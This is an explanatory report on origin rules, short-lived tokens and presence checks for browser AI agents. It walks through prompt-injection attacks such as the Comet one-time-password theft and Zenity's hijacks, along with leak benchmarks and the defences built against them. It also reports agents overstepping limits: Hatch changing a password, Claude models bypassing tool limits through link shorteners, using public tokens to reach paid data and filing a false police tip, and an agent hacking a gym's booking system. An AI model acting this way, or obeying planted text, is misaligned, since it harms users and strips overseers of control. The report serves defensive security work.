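# Origin rules, short-lived tokens and operator-presence checks for AI agents that act for a user

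## How an agent borrows its user's authority

An AI agent is a program, driven by a language model, that clicks, types, opens pages and calls other services to complete a person's task. People use agents to sort an inbox, book a trip or file expenses, for example, and nearly all of that work requires a login. The usual solution is to let the agent work in accounts where the person has already logged in. The mail provider, bank or employer then receives requests that carry the person's own credentials and responds as it would to the person.

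The agent therefore starts with far more access than any one task requires. Three controls can reduce that access. Origin rules limit which websites an agent may read, act on and carry data between. Short-lived tokens are credentials that expire quickly and work for one purpose. Operator-presence checks block an action unless a person is present when it happens. ("Operator" here means the person in charge of the agent's session, normally the user, although some AI companies use the word for the business that deploys a model.) All three cause interruptions, failed tasks or delays for the user.

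### What an agent does in a browser

A browser agent works in a loop. Software around the model captures the current page and passes it to the model with the user's request. The model returns an action, the software carries it out in the browser, and the loop repeats with the resulting page.

The captured page is either a screenshot or the accessibility tree, a text outline that browsers maintain for screen readers and that lists each button and text box with its label. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes a form field, labelled "Total Weight (kg)", that took more than 100 lines of page code but only two short entries in the accessibility tree. The tree gave the text box the reference number 39, and the model filled it in by issuing a call to type certain words into element 39. The model clicks, scrolls and moves to a new address the same way. Vardanyan, who founded a company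 that sells a browser agent, describes running one for a year on real work with full access to logged-in sessions.

Other agents skip the page and use the interface that many services offer for programs. An agent can send a structured request, such as one for every message since 1 March with "receipt" in the subject line, and get a list back. It still needs a credential that gives access to the user's account.

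### Origins, cookies and tokens

Browsers keep websites apart by origin, which is the combination of scheme, host name and port in a web address. In `https://mail.example.com:443/inbox`, the scheme is `https`, the host is `mail.example.com`, and the port is `443`, a number that identifies one service on the machine at that address. (Browsers normally hide 443 because it is the default for `https`.) The rest, `/inbox`, is not part of the origin, so this webmail's inbox and settings pages share one. A payments page at `https://pay.example.com` has a different origin, even if the same company runs it. All three parts must match exactly, so one extra character in the host name makes a different origin.

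A session cookie keeps a person logged in. The web's basic protocol does not link one request to the next, so after a successful login the site generates a long random string, records which account it belongs to, and sends it to the browser. The browser attaches the string to each later request to that site. The site checks the string instead of the password until the session ends, which on some sites takes weeks.

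When an agent presses "Send" in the user's logged-in browser, the browser sends the same request, with the same cookie, as it would if the user had clicked. The cookie identifies the account but does not show who or what decided to press the button. A site can look for clues that an agent is acting, such as typing speed, but an agent that uses the user's own browser and connection leaves few of them, and they only support a guess.

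Service interfaces mostly use access tokens instead. An access token is a credential that lets its holder call a service within stated limits until it expires. For example, a mail provider might issue one that permits reading messages but not sending them, whereas a cookie normally allows everything the user can do on the site. Like a cookie, though, an ordinary token works for whoever holds it and doesn't show whether the user asked for a particular call or the model came up with it. The service may have a record of which application received the token, but that doesn't settle who initiated the call.

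### When a page hijacks the agent

The model receives the user's request and the page's content as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting text in something the agent will read, such as a web page, a comment or an email, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction. The attack is indirect because the attacker never touches the agent or the user's machine.

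In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib, two security specialists at the browser company Brave, published *Agentic Browser Security*, which demonstrated an attack on Perplexity's AI browser, Comet. They hid instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. When a user opened the post and clicked Comet's button for summarising the page, the agent read the hidden text and followed it. It copied the email address from the user's Perplexity account page and used it to start a new login, which made Perplexity email a one-time password. The agent then opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, read the password, and posted it with the email address as a reply to the Reddit comment. The attacker could use both to take over the account, and the user did not have to do anything after clicking the summary button.

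The attack did not require breaking into Gmail, which served the message because the request came with a valid session cookie. A one-time password is supposed to prove that the person logging in controls the inbox, but an agent with access to the inbox can supply that proof to anyone. The planted text sent the agent to Perplexity's address with a dot added at the end of the host name. Browsers match origins exactly, so they treat this as a different site, where the existing login did not apply and the agent could ask for a new password. The same-origin policy stops one site's scripts from reading another site's data, but it does not cover reading done by the agent.

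The attack was staged, and Brave was developing a rival assistant at the time, but the flaw was real. Perplexity acknowledged it within two days and shipped a fix, which a retest the next day found incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was fixed, but after publishing on 20 August, Chaikin and Sahib found that it was not. Sahib's later post *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* mentions several further disclosures, which Sahib takes as proof that the whole industry has the problem. It adds that OpenAI adopted some of Brave's recommendations in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

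Developers can train models to resist planted text and filter pages for it. Vardanyan objects that these defences make such attacks less likely to succeed but do not eliminate them, and that even a 1% failure rate is too high for an agent with access to someone's bank, email and employer. If each hostile page had an independent 1% chance of taking over the agent, an agent that met a hundred of them would have about a 63% chance of being taken over at least once. Real attacks are not independent, and the risk is worse because an attacker can reuse wording that works. The Comet demonstration suggests a different approach, which is to ask why an agent that was summarising a Reddit post could open Gmail at all.

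### When the agent misjudges with no attacker

An agent can also do harm when nobody is trying to mislead it. Some of the clearest reported cases come from Meta's tests of Hatch, the codename for an agent meant to shop, book restaurants and manage inboxes for consumers. The Information reported them in *Inside Meta's Efforts to Ensure Its Upcoming 'Hatch' AI Agent Won't Go Rogue*, and Kumari relays them in *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers*. A Meta employee reported in August 2026 that Hatch, after getting into the employee's Gmail, had changed the password of an account on a health-tracking website without permission. In other tests Hatch sent an email that nobody had approved, moved Chase Travel points into a hospitality account instead of doing the expected task, and revealed a password stored in a Gmail account set up for the agent. It also steered an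 employee into ordering from a scam website, though that scam was aimed at shoppers in general rather than at the agent.

These accounts are second-hand and don't include the number of tests Meta ran, so they are little help in estimating how often an agent goes wrong. In most of them, Hatch had legitimate access to the account and used it for something its user had not asked for. The mail provider can't tell whether an agent is opening an inbox to find a message or to reset a password. Meta has reportedly since made Hatch stop and ask before certain sensitive actions, and has moved password-reset links and login codes into a separate vault.

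The fullest published record of misjudgement is Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), released on 9 October. It describes cases in which the company's Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on one of their own tools. Anthropic rates the real-world impact as minimal. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* goes through the cases one by one. Some were blunders. An unreleased model was supposed to work on a practice copy of a government form, but the copy did not load, or the model accidentally closed it, and the model submitted the real form instead. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission but submitted several times because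 it expected one more confirmation page. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* (2026) reports that the forms included 20 visa applications sent through the US State Department's site, all incomplete and none processed.

Anthropic classifies most of the cases as persistence, meaning that Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Claude Mythos 5 twice used access tokens that public websites give to every visitor's browser, and so reached data that the agencies charge for. The servers accepted the tokens because such tokens work for whoever holds them. Several models, including Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5, also used free link-shortening services to get past a length limit that Anthropic had placed on some of its page-fetching tools, partly as a defence against injection. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are much stronger than Haiku,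 so greater ability does not seem to prevent this behaviour. Controls on an agent have to withstand the agent's own workarounds as well as outsiders.

In the case that drew the most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and performing them when it came to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips on unsolved murders. It filled in the form, writing that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, ruled out purchases, logins, new accounts, destructive submissions and typing in personal data, but did not mention forms. Whoever wrote them had tried to anticipate harmful actions and missed one. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing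 sample content and not trying to deceive anyone.

According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, the AI submitted the tip at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic was lucky that the tip had landed in spam and never reached an investigator. The tip is a clear example of an unattended action, one that takes effect when nobody is in a position to see and stop it.

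In most of these cases, Claude was not working inside anyone's account. The tip form was open to the public, and the model left the name and contact fields blank. The cases are therefore evidence about an agent's judgement and only indirectly about borrowed authority. An agent that made the same mistake while logged in as its user would have made it in the user's name. Anthropic's remedy, cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, would not work for consumer browser agents because they need the live web.

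According to the news agency Anadolu, an Australian man reportedly asked an agent to get him into a full Pilates class, and the agent hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's reservation to move him up the waiting list. The security expert Bruce Schneier described this to Anadolu as an AI doing "the thing you want in a way you didn't want".

### One errand and three questions

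Suppose a user's browser is logged in to twelve sites: a webmail account, an employer's expense site, a phone company, a bank, a payroll site, a health-records portal, an online shop, an airline, a tax office, a photo store and two social networks. The user asks an agent to copy six hotel receipts from the webmail into the expense site and then pay the phone bill. The task needs only three of the sites, but with no controls in place, the agent holds working credentials for all twelve.

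Both kinds of failure can happen on this errand. Anyone who knows the user's address can send an email that looks like a seventh hotel receipt but contains text telling the agent to forward the user's bank statements or pay a different phone account. Even without an attacker, the agent might file one receipt twice, enter a total in the wrong currency, pay a bill that the user had already settled by phone, or pick the wrong day for a hotel stay. When Vardanyan's team tested ChatGPT Atlas in October 2025, the browser often failed to choose the right date in a calendar widget, sometimes after minutes of trying. Models have improved a great deal since, but an expense site will still accept a wrong date if the agent enters one.

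Origin rules limit where the agent may act. For this errand the list would have three entries, which puts the bank, the health records and the other seven sites out of reach. But the list has to include the webmail, which is where a stranger's text can get in. The agent also has to carry the receipts from the webmail to the expense site, so a flat ban on moving data between sites would make the task impossible.

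Copying six receipts and paying one bill might take an agent ten minutes, but the session cookies it uses may stay valid for weeks. A stolen credential is much less useful if it expires when the task should be finished and permits only reading mail or only paying that bill. These limits would not stop a hijack that begins and ends within the ten minutes, as the one on Comet could have.

Agents keep working after their users leave; the computer scientist John Thickstun told Anadolu that a user can take a shower or go to sleep in the meantime. After the police tip became public, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task, which assumes that such a person is around. For the user with the receipts, being present matters most when the agent pays the phone bill. An employee can usually withdraw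 a mistaken expense claim, but getting money back from a phone company is harder, and the user may well be away by then. A presence check would hold the payment until the user came back, but it would not show that the user had read the amount and agreed to it.

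## Why the same-origin policy does not restrain an agent

The same-origin policy dates from 1995, according to the University of Washington. It lets a person safely keep a bank's site open in one tab and a dubious site in another, but it does very little to limit an agent that can use both tabs.

### What the policy checks

*The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), an internet standards document, sets out the same-origin rule. A page may access another page's data if and only if the two addresses have the same scheme, host and port. The table applies this test to a webmail inbox at `https://mail.example.com/inbox`.

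| Other address | What differs | Access |
|---|---|---|
| `https://mail.example.com/settings` | Only the path | Allowed |
| `https://mail.example.com:443/inbox` | Nothing, as 443 is the default port for `https` | Allowed |
| `http://mail.example.com/inbox` | Scheme, and with it the default port | Blocked |
| `https://pay.example.com/` | Host | Blocked |
| `https://example.com/inbox` | Host | Blocked |
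| `https://mail.example.com:8443/inbox` | Port | Blocked |
| `https://mail.example.com./inbox` | Host, by one final dot | Blocked |

The scheme is part of the origin because an attacker on the same network can alter an unencrypted `http` page and could otherwise use it to access the encrypted version of the site. The last row shows the trick used in the Comet attack.

The policy restricts reading much more than displaying or sending. web.dev's *Same-origin policy* explains that a page can usually show another site's page inside a frame (also called an iframe), but its scripts cannot read what the frame contains. A page can also submit a form to another site. Letting pages send data is tolerable partly because a script that cannot read the bank's page has none of the bank's data to send. That reason does not apply to an agent that has already read the bank's page and holds some of its data.

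### The agent as a go-between

The policy does not apply to a person who copies a hotel total from an email into an expense form. The person can see both sites and chooses what to move. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, call this a manual flow, which the user has authorised. They count a transfer as a violation when software makes it without the user's explicit involvement. In an ordinary browser, that software is a script.

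In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues examined two open-source agentic browsers and seven browser extensions and found much the same design throughout. The browser still runs each website in its own isolated process, but the agent's software runs outside this isolation, in separate, more privileged processes that receive page content from any of the sites.

In the errand with the six receipts, the agent opens the webmail and reads the first hotel's total. The total goes into the agent's interaction history, the running record of the user's instructions, the pages the agent has seen and its own replies. The software feeds this history back to the model as it works. The agent then opens the expense site and types the total into a box. No script on the expense site has requested anything from the webmail, so the browser has no cross-origin request to check. If the history also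 held a bank balance from an earlier task, the agent could type that into the box too.

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) reports this mixing in tests of seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026. Each test page mentioned animals that a fictional person named Alice liked. Near the end of the experiments, the researchers asked Comet for all the animals Alice liked, and it listed seven from past conversations and pages.

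The products differed in whether their agents could read frames from other origins. Comet, Claude for Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, and ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode all did. Brave's Leo, Microsoft's Copilot in Edge and Firefox's AI mode did not, although Copilot freely read other open tabs. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that, where an agent can read across origins, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to planted text. They built a working attack on Atlas in which a page stole data from a frame inside it and a frame stole data from the page around it. Claude, Gemini and Comet refused their simple planted instruction, but they did not try more sophisticated ones.

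### SOPBench

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, SOPBench, to measure how often agents carry private data from one site to another. It pairs ten kinds of source page (online shop, bank, airline, email, calendar, messages, HR portal, document workspace, health insurer and pharmacy) with five destinations (X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms), for a total of 50 pairings. Most of the pages are synthetic, written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with invented personal details so that no real user's data was at risk.

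In the main test, the user first asks the agent for something private on the source page, such as the delivery address for the latest order. The user then gives it an unrelated job on the destination page, such as replying to a comment. An attacker has planted text on that page telling the agent to disclose the address. The run counts as a violation only if the agent's text exactly matches the private item the attacker wanted.

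Wang and colleagues tested five browsers. VisualWebArena and SeeAct are older research systems, BrowserOS is a current open-source browser, and Comet and Atlas are commercial products.

#### With no attacker

Wang and colleagues also ran a smaller test on BrowserOS alone, with no planted text. They put the source page in a frame inside the destination page and gave the agent an innocent request, such as summarising the whole page into a text box on it. The violation rate was 1.00 for all three models and every pairing they tried.

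That number is less significant than it seems, because a user who asks for a summary of the whole page has more or less asked for the frame's contents. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also point out that frames from other sites now seldom hold secrets, because many sites block framing and browsers limit the cookies that frames receive. The reverse case, a hostile advertisement framed inside a page that holds private data, is more worrying.

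Wang and colleagues saw no violations when the agent visited the source and destination pages one after the other, with no planted text. This is reassuring for the receipts errand, which also moves from one site to the next, because it suggests that an agent does not paste bank details into an expense claim unprompted.

An agent can also leak a secret through its actions. *AgentTell* (2026), a benchmark covering 9,760 sessions with six models, measures what a site can infer from the agent's choices, with no planted text and the same-origin policy intact. An agent that had read its user's pharmacy page might avoid sugary products on a shopping site, and the shop could guess from the clicks that the user has diabetes. SOPBench would not count this as a violation because the agent never typed the secret. *AgentTell* also cites a 2026 finding that web agents overshare about five times more through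 actions than through typed text.

#### With planted text

Wang and colleagues wrote some of the planted text by hand to look like normal page content, such as a reply on X or a note on how to handle a GitHub issue. The table gives the approximate median violation rate for this hand-written text across the 50 pairings. Each open-source browser was run 100 times per pairing.

| Browser | GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI o3 | GPT-5.4 |
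|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| SeeAct | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| BrowserOS | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

A more capable model was not reliably safer. GPT-5.4 did better than its smaller version in BrowserOS but worse in SeeAct. The software around the model may explain part of this, since BrowserOS always warns its model about planted instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that recent products generally have lower rates partly because of stronger safety training.

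How often BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked data depended heavily on the destination. On Reddit, the leak rate ranged from 0.03 to 0.42 depending on the source, with an average of 0.20. On Google Forms, it was 1.00 for nine of the ten sources and 0.81 for the HR portal. An attacker who creates a form controls the whole page, not just a post or comment as on Reddit. Forms also often ask for personal details, so the planted request probably looks less odd there.

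In the other, automated method, one model proposed versions of the planted text, the full browsing task ran with each, another model scored how close it came to a leak, and the best versions went into the next round. For BrowserOS with GPT-5.4, this raised the average on Reddit from 0.20 to a little over 0.5, so the agent's apparent resistance was largely to a particular wording. Against VisualWebArena with o3 on GitHub pages, however, hand-written text succeeded more often than automated text for every kind of source.

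A person had to run each test on Comet and Atlas, so each pairing had only three runs, all with hand-written text. Atlas, using GPT-5.5, leaked in 99 of its 150 runs. Comet leaked in 92 of 150 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its rate with GPT-5.4 was similar. On Google Forms the two products leaked in 116 of 120 runs. These totals are informative, but three runs are too few to judge a single pairing, because a browser that leaks 40% of the time would leak in all three about once in 16 tries.

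### Detecting the planted text

A browser could scan each page for planted text and refuse to let the agent work on a contaminated one. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on 100 contaminated and 100 clean pages for each of five destinations. The false-negative rate is the share of contaminated pages a detector missed, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean pages it flagged. The ranges are across the five destinations.

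| Detector | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| WebSentinel | 0.00–0.01 | 0.06–0.44 |
| WARD | 0.00–0.02 | 0.26–0.47 |
| PromptArmor | 0.00–0.18 | 0.12–0.44 |
| BrowseSafe | 0.41–0.64 | 0.07–0.39 |
| DataSentinel | 0.27–1.00 | 0.00–0.85 |

WebSentinel and WARD caught nearly every attack but would raise too many false alarms for comfortable use. A detector with a 30% false-positive rate would flag at least one of six genuine hotel receipts about 88% of the time, if its errors were independent. WebSentinel came closest to being usable on GitHub pages, where it missed no attacks and flagged 6% of clean pages. BrowseSafe missed around half of the attacks, and DataSentinel missed every attack on X and Discord.

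The false-positive rates are harder to interpret because the clean pages came from the real web, while SOPBench's own pages are mostly synthetic. The two sets may therefore differ in more than the planted text. No detector of this kind could have helped in the framed-page test, where nothing was planted.

### How far the results reach

The synthetic pages do not seem to have inflated the rates. Wang and colleagues also ran BrowserOS on saved copies of real pages, with three kinds of source and three destinations, and got rates from 0.40 to 0.98 with GPT-5.4 and higher rates with o3. (Their text names Reddit as the third destination, but their results list Google Forms.) However, the saved copies lack the spam filters and moderators that remove some planted text from live sites.

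The exact-match criterion lowers the rates, because an agent that reworded a private message or disclosed half of an address would have passed. But each planted instruction targeted the item that the user had just asked the agent to look up, which raises the rates. A real attacker would seldom know what an agent had just read, though the instruction "post whatever you last read" might work nearly as well.

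The individual rates in SOPBench have probably aged, since newer models have come out since the benchmark appeared in June, and SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was retiring Atlas. But the route that data takes through the interaction history is part of how these products work. *Agentic anarchy* also describes demonstrations that month in which the security company Zenity used planted text to hijack the agents in Comet, Edge, Chrome and Atlas, as well as the Claude extension. Zenity found Gemini in Chrome harder to hijack than the others, and Google was the only one of the five makers to fix every flaw that Zenity reported.

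Violations in SOPBench are also an imperfect measure of harm. *SPIDES* (2026), a proposal for controlling data flows in browser agents, describes a harmless task that crosses origins, in which the agent carries a product's name from one site to another. It also describes a task in which planted text tells the agent to copy the user's account-recovery email address into the profile's bio field. A rule that compares origins would allow this because the address and the bio field are on the same site.

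Barth noted in 2011 that origins are a coarse way to separate web content. At many universities, all student websites share a host name and therefore an origin, even though the students have no reason to trust one another. Webmail has a similar problem because a stranger's email and the user's bank notices share an origin. Chrome's origin sets limit the sites an agent may use for a task, and SOPGuard, a defence built by Wang and colleagues, tracks where each piece of text came from. Both work at the level of origins, so neither can tell the stranger's email from the bank's.

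## Limiting the sites an agent may read and act on

An origin set is a list of the origins that an agent may use during one task. The agent may read pages on a read-only origin, and may also click and type on a read-writable one. It cannot access any other origin during the task, even if the user is logged in there.

The browser has to enforce the list, because planted text that can persuade a model to steal can also persuade it to ignore a rule in its instructions. The browser also has to cover every route to a site. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) barred an agent from navigating directly to the forum Hacker News, but it could still get there by searching on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result. A check that runs whenever the browser is about to load a page covers both routes.

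### Chrome's origin sets and critic

Google set out a full design in December 2025, as it prepared to let its Gemini model act inside Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) calls the lists of permitted sites Agent Origin Sets. Parker works on Chrome's security team, and the post covers both plans and finished work.

In this design, a planner model reads pages and picks actions. When it proposes an origin, a separate gating function checks whether that origin is relevant to the user's task and, if so, adds it to the read-only or the read-writable set. The gating function never receives web content, so text planted in a page cannot reach it directly. Planted text can still make the planner propose a bad site, but the gating function must then judge that site relevant to the user's request before adding it.

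Chrome also filters what the planner receives. Many pages contain frames from other companies, such as advertisements. If a frame's origin is not on the list, Chrome does not pass the frame to the model, so the model cannot follow instructions in it or leak its contents. The user still sees the frame.

This filter misses content that a site lets an outside company's script write into the main page, because that content takes on the page's own origin. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, examined 1,270 real pages and found that browsers' standard way of attributing content assigns 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. Hiding frames would not remove those elements.

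When the planner tries to open a page from an origin that isn't yet on the readable list, another model checks whether the origin is relevant before Chrome adds it to the list and loads the page. The same check applies when a page itself sends the browser to a new origin.

A further rule covers web addresses, which can carry data. If planted text causes the agent to open `https://attacker.example/?balance=4120`, the attacker's server receives the balance in the request, whatever the page shows. Chrome therefore allows an address written by the model only if it is known and public. This check follows a fixed rule rather than a model's judgement.

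The User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Gemini, reviews each action after the planner has chosen it. The critic sees only metadata about the action and no raw page content, and it approves the action or rejects it. After a rejection, the planner gets feedback and tries again, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user. (Chrome also asks the user to confirm some steps, such as payments.)

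Keeping web content away from the critic protects it from planted text but also limits what it can detect. If the metadata amounts to "click Submit on the expense site", the action fits the user's request even when the total in the form is wrong. Parker accepts that the critic has less context but argues that its task is also simpler.

### What shipped, and what broke

Chrome's first version tracked only the read-writable set, so it could restrict where the agent acted, but the separate limit on what it read was still to come. Parker explains that it is hard to get the balance right before seeing how the limits affect users' real tasks. PPC Land's *Chrome auto browse lets AI agents book travel and fill forms alone* reported that Google first offered the resulting feature, auto browse, only to paying subscribers in the United States.

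The code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project that Chrome is built on, shows part of the implementation. In an undated copy of its settings, origin gating and a prompt before the agent enters a sensitive site are on by default, but the check on new origins is off. Another setting, on by default, allows the agent's tool requests to add new origins implicitly. Comments in the code describe a trial mode in which Chrome checks a new origin with a server but only logs the result. Google can change settings like these remotely for some or all users, so a particular copy of Chrome may behave differently.

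By August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) was describing the critic as a working part of auto browse. On origins, Berschadski, a product director for Chrome's business version, wrote only that Google was "extending" its existing isolation of websites to agents, so it is unclear whether the read-only set had shipped.

In June 2026 Google also fixed three flaws, all of which it rated medium severity, in Actor, the Chrome component that carries out the agent's actions. MITRE's *CVE-2026-11184* (2026), OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-11018* (2026) and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-54207 · Google · Google Chrome* (2026) all give the same one-sentence description, that a specially made web page could bypass navigation restrictions. The description is too short to tell whether the bypass defeated origin gating or the separate list of sensitive sites. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop*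 (2026), the notes for Chrome 151, lists a fourth Actor flaw, which Google found itself and rated high.

In the demonstrations that Zenity presented in August, Gemini in Chrome had a block meant to keep its agent away from pages served by the user's own computer. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* reports that the block quickly failed. Perplexity barred Comet's agent from local files, and Zenity got around that barrier twice. Browser rules can therefore fail, but a company can fix a flaw in one with an update, whereas nobody has found an equivalent fix for a model's tendency to obey planted text.

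### The receipts errand with a three-site list

For the receipts errand, a good gating function would make the webmail read-only, make the expense site and the phone company's site read-writable, and exclude the other nine sites where the user is logged in. If a fake receipt contained instructions to open the bank's site and download statements, the browser would refuse to load that site.

The nine sites are still not completely safe, because many of them send login codes by email, a practice the Comet attack exploited. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes how Zenity did the same through Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. In the receipts errand, a stranger could make the agent read such a code, but the agent could write it only on the employer's expense site or the phone company's site, where the stranger probably couldn't see it.

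That protection depends on the webmail staying read-only, which is difficult because Parker counts clicking as acting, and an agent normally has to click to open or search messages. The agent also can't type in a message's URL, since that URL isn't public. Chrome's design allows the user to open the six receipts and share those tabs with the agent, but the user would then have done much of the work. Otherwise the webmail has to become writable, which would also let the agent click Send.

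Harm is also possible within a permitted site. Planted text could give the agent a different phone account to pay, and the payment would still go through the phone company's site. *SPIDES* reports that its same-site leak of a recovery email address succeeded in all 25 runs against SOPGuard, the defence by Wang and colleagues. SOPGuard never asked for approval.

Data can also leak from one permitted site to another. The webmail contains notices from the bank, so an account balance could end up in an expense claim. The list of permitted sites cannot prevent this, because the agent is supposed to carry text between these sites. Distinguishing a hotel total from a bank balance requires labels on the data.

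### Coarser and finer lines

OpenAI's browser, Atlas, came with a logged-out mode in which the agent works without the user's logins. This mode needs no list of sites and suits tasks like comparing phone tariffs. It doesn't work for the receipts, because all three sites require a login. A logged-out agent can still fill in public forms, as the false tip to the Philadelphia police showed.

In Anthropic's Claude extension, the user grants or revokes access site by site, so no model has to guess which sites a task needs. However, a permission can outlast its task, so over months the list of allowed sites may grow to cover most of what the user does online. Site permissions also do little to protect the contents of an inbox once the user has allowed the webmail site. Zenity's attack on the extension began with a request to summarise recent email and gave the attacker the victim's mail and access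 to their files. Zenity reports that it worked even in the mode where Claude is supposed to ask before acting. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic classified the reports as "informative", and the flaws remained unpatched in August 2026.

Meng and colleagues check individual web requests instead of whole sites. A click at some point on the screen could mean anything, but if it changes something on a site, the browser normally has to send the server a request with a definite meaning. Their system, CELLMATE, is a browser extension that compares each request with the actions allowed for the task. It relies on an agent sitemap, a file in which a site's developers match requests to named actions. On Amazon, for instance, a request to an address containing `place-order` would match an action called PlaceOrder. A rule could allow that action only once and only for a total of up to $50, so the agent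 could not check out two $49 carts.

This would solve the webmail problem in the receipts errand. A sitemap could list opening, searching and sending messages as separate actions, so the agent could open and search messages without being able to forward them. On the phone company's site, a rule could permit one payment up to the amount of the bill.

Meng and colleagues tested the CELLMATE extension on GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The user's task was to comment on an issue or upvote it. Scripts simulating a completely hijacked agent attempted 12 attacks, such as deleting a project or stealing an access token, and CELLMATE blocked all 12. The enforcement worked in this test, but every attack needed an action that the task's rules did not allow. CELLMATE does not stop misuse of permitted actions, such as a harmful comment posted by an agent that is allowed to comment.

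The extension added only a small delay. A sequence of 11 page loads took 13.93 seconds without it and between 14.94 and 16.02 seconds with it, depending on the size of the sitemap, an increase of 7.25% to 15%. The larger obstacle is that websites would have to publish and maintain sitemaps. Meng and colleagues wrote one for 51 GitLab functions by hand, and where a sitemap is incomplete, the user is no better protected than before. Iqbal argues that sites have adopted even established security measures slowly and unevenly, which makes wide adoption of a new one doubtful.

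### When the list is too narrow

CELLMATE accepts the request "purchase a coffee maker on Amazon" but rejects "purchase a coffee maker" as too vague, because it doesn't name a site. This is safe, but one of the main reasons to use an agent is to look through shops the user hasn't thought of.

The best measurements of how narrow lists affect task completion come from lists of tools rather than sites. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model write a list of permitted tools for each task from the user's request alone, before the agent saw any outside content. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 short office, travel and banking tasks, agents with such a list completed at most two fewer tasks than unrestricted agents. On a 20-task sample from Toolathlon, whose tasks take dozens of steps across many applications, the list lowered the success rate for three of the four models tested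 and made no difference for Claude Opus 5.

In one failed task, the user asked the agent to work through an emailed to-do list. The model writing the permissions withheld the email-sending tool because the user had not asked to send any email, but one item on the list required a reply. A site list would cause a similar failure if it left out a hotel's website and the hotel's email contained only a link to a receipt there. Missing permissions can also waste time. On Toolathlon, agents sometimes retried blocked calls until they reached a limit of 200.

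Chrome avoids some of these failures by letting the list grow during a task, but pages the agent has read, including hostile ones, may prompt the additions. An attacker could register a domain whose name suggests hotel receipts and put a link to it in a fake receipt, and a relevance check might approve the domain. Sapien, the more elaborate system that Tiffany and colleagues propose, can similarly leave a gap in the permissions and fill it once the agent has fetched, say, the to-do list. An attacker who controls that document can influence the resulting permissions.

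Login and payment pages also lengthen the list. An expense site may send the browser to the employer's login service at another origin and back. The phone company may put its card form in a frame run by a payment processor, and if Chrome hides the frame, the agent cannot see where to enter the card number. The user's bank may then open a page to confirm the payment. Three sites can become six origins, including the bank that the list was supposed to exclude. Chromium has a setting that gates by site instead of by origin, so that `mail.example.com` and `pay.example.com` count as one. It would reduce problems with redirects inside one company, but would also give the agent access to all of that company's services. The setting is off in the undated copy of the settings.

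### When the list is too broad

An origin can contain more than a user would expect. Google Docs and Google Forms share the origin `https://docs.google.com`, so an agent with permission to edit the user's documents could also fill in a form created by a stranger.

Tiffany and colleagues also measured how much protection a tool list gives when an attacker fully controls the agent. They checked whether the list still permitted a sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal.

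| Model | Attacks blocked on AgentDojo | Attacks blocked on Toolathlon sample |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 35.0% |

The difference comes mostly from the attacks. Tiffany and colleagues paired AgentDojo's tasks with attacker goals that often needed a tool the task did not, just as stealing bank statements needs a site that the receipts errand does not. For Toolathlon, they wrote attacker goals that used the task's own tools, as paying the wrong phone account would. A site list should likewise work well against attacks that need another site and poorly against those that don't, although these tests did not measure site lists directly.

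Sapien did better because its rules also cover the order of the calls and the values in them. It blocked between 62.5% and 85.0% of the attacks on the Toolathlon sample and completed 43 of 80 task runs, compared with 45 for unrestricted agents. But its rules took longer to write, at 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, depending on the model, compared with 18 to 23 seconds for a plain list.

Users are unlikely to notice that a list of allowed sites is too broad, because an extra site causes no trouble until an attacker uses it, whereas a list that is too narrow makes the task fail. *Ajar* (2026) points out that a defence normally receives only the calls the agent proposes, so an ordinary run does not show what else the defence would have allowed. *Ajar* therefore also tests the defence with calls that the task doesn't need and counts how often it refuses them.

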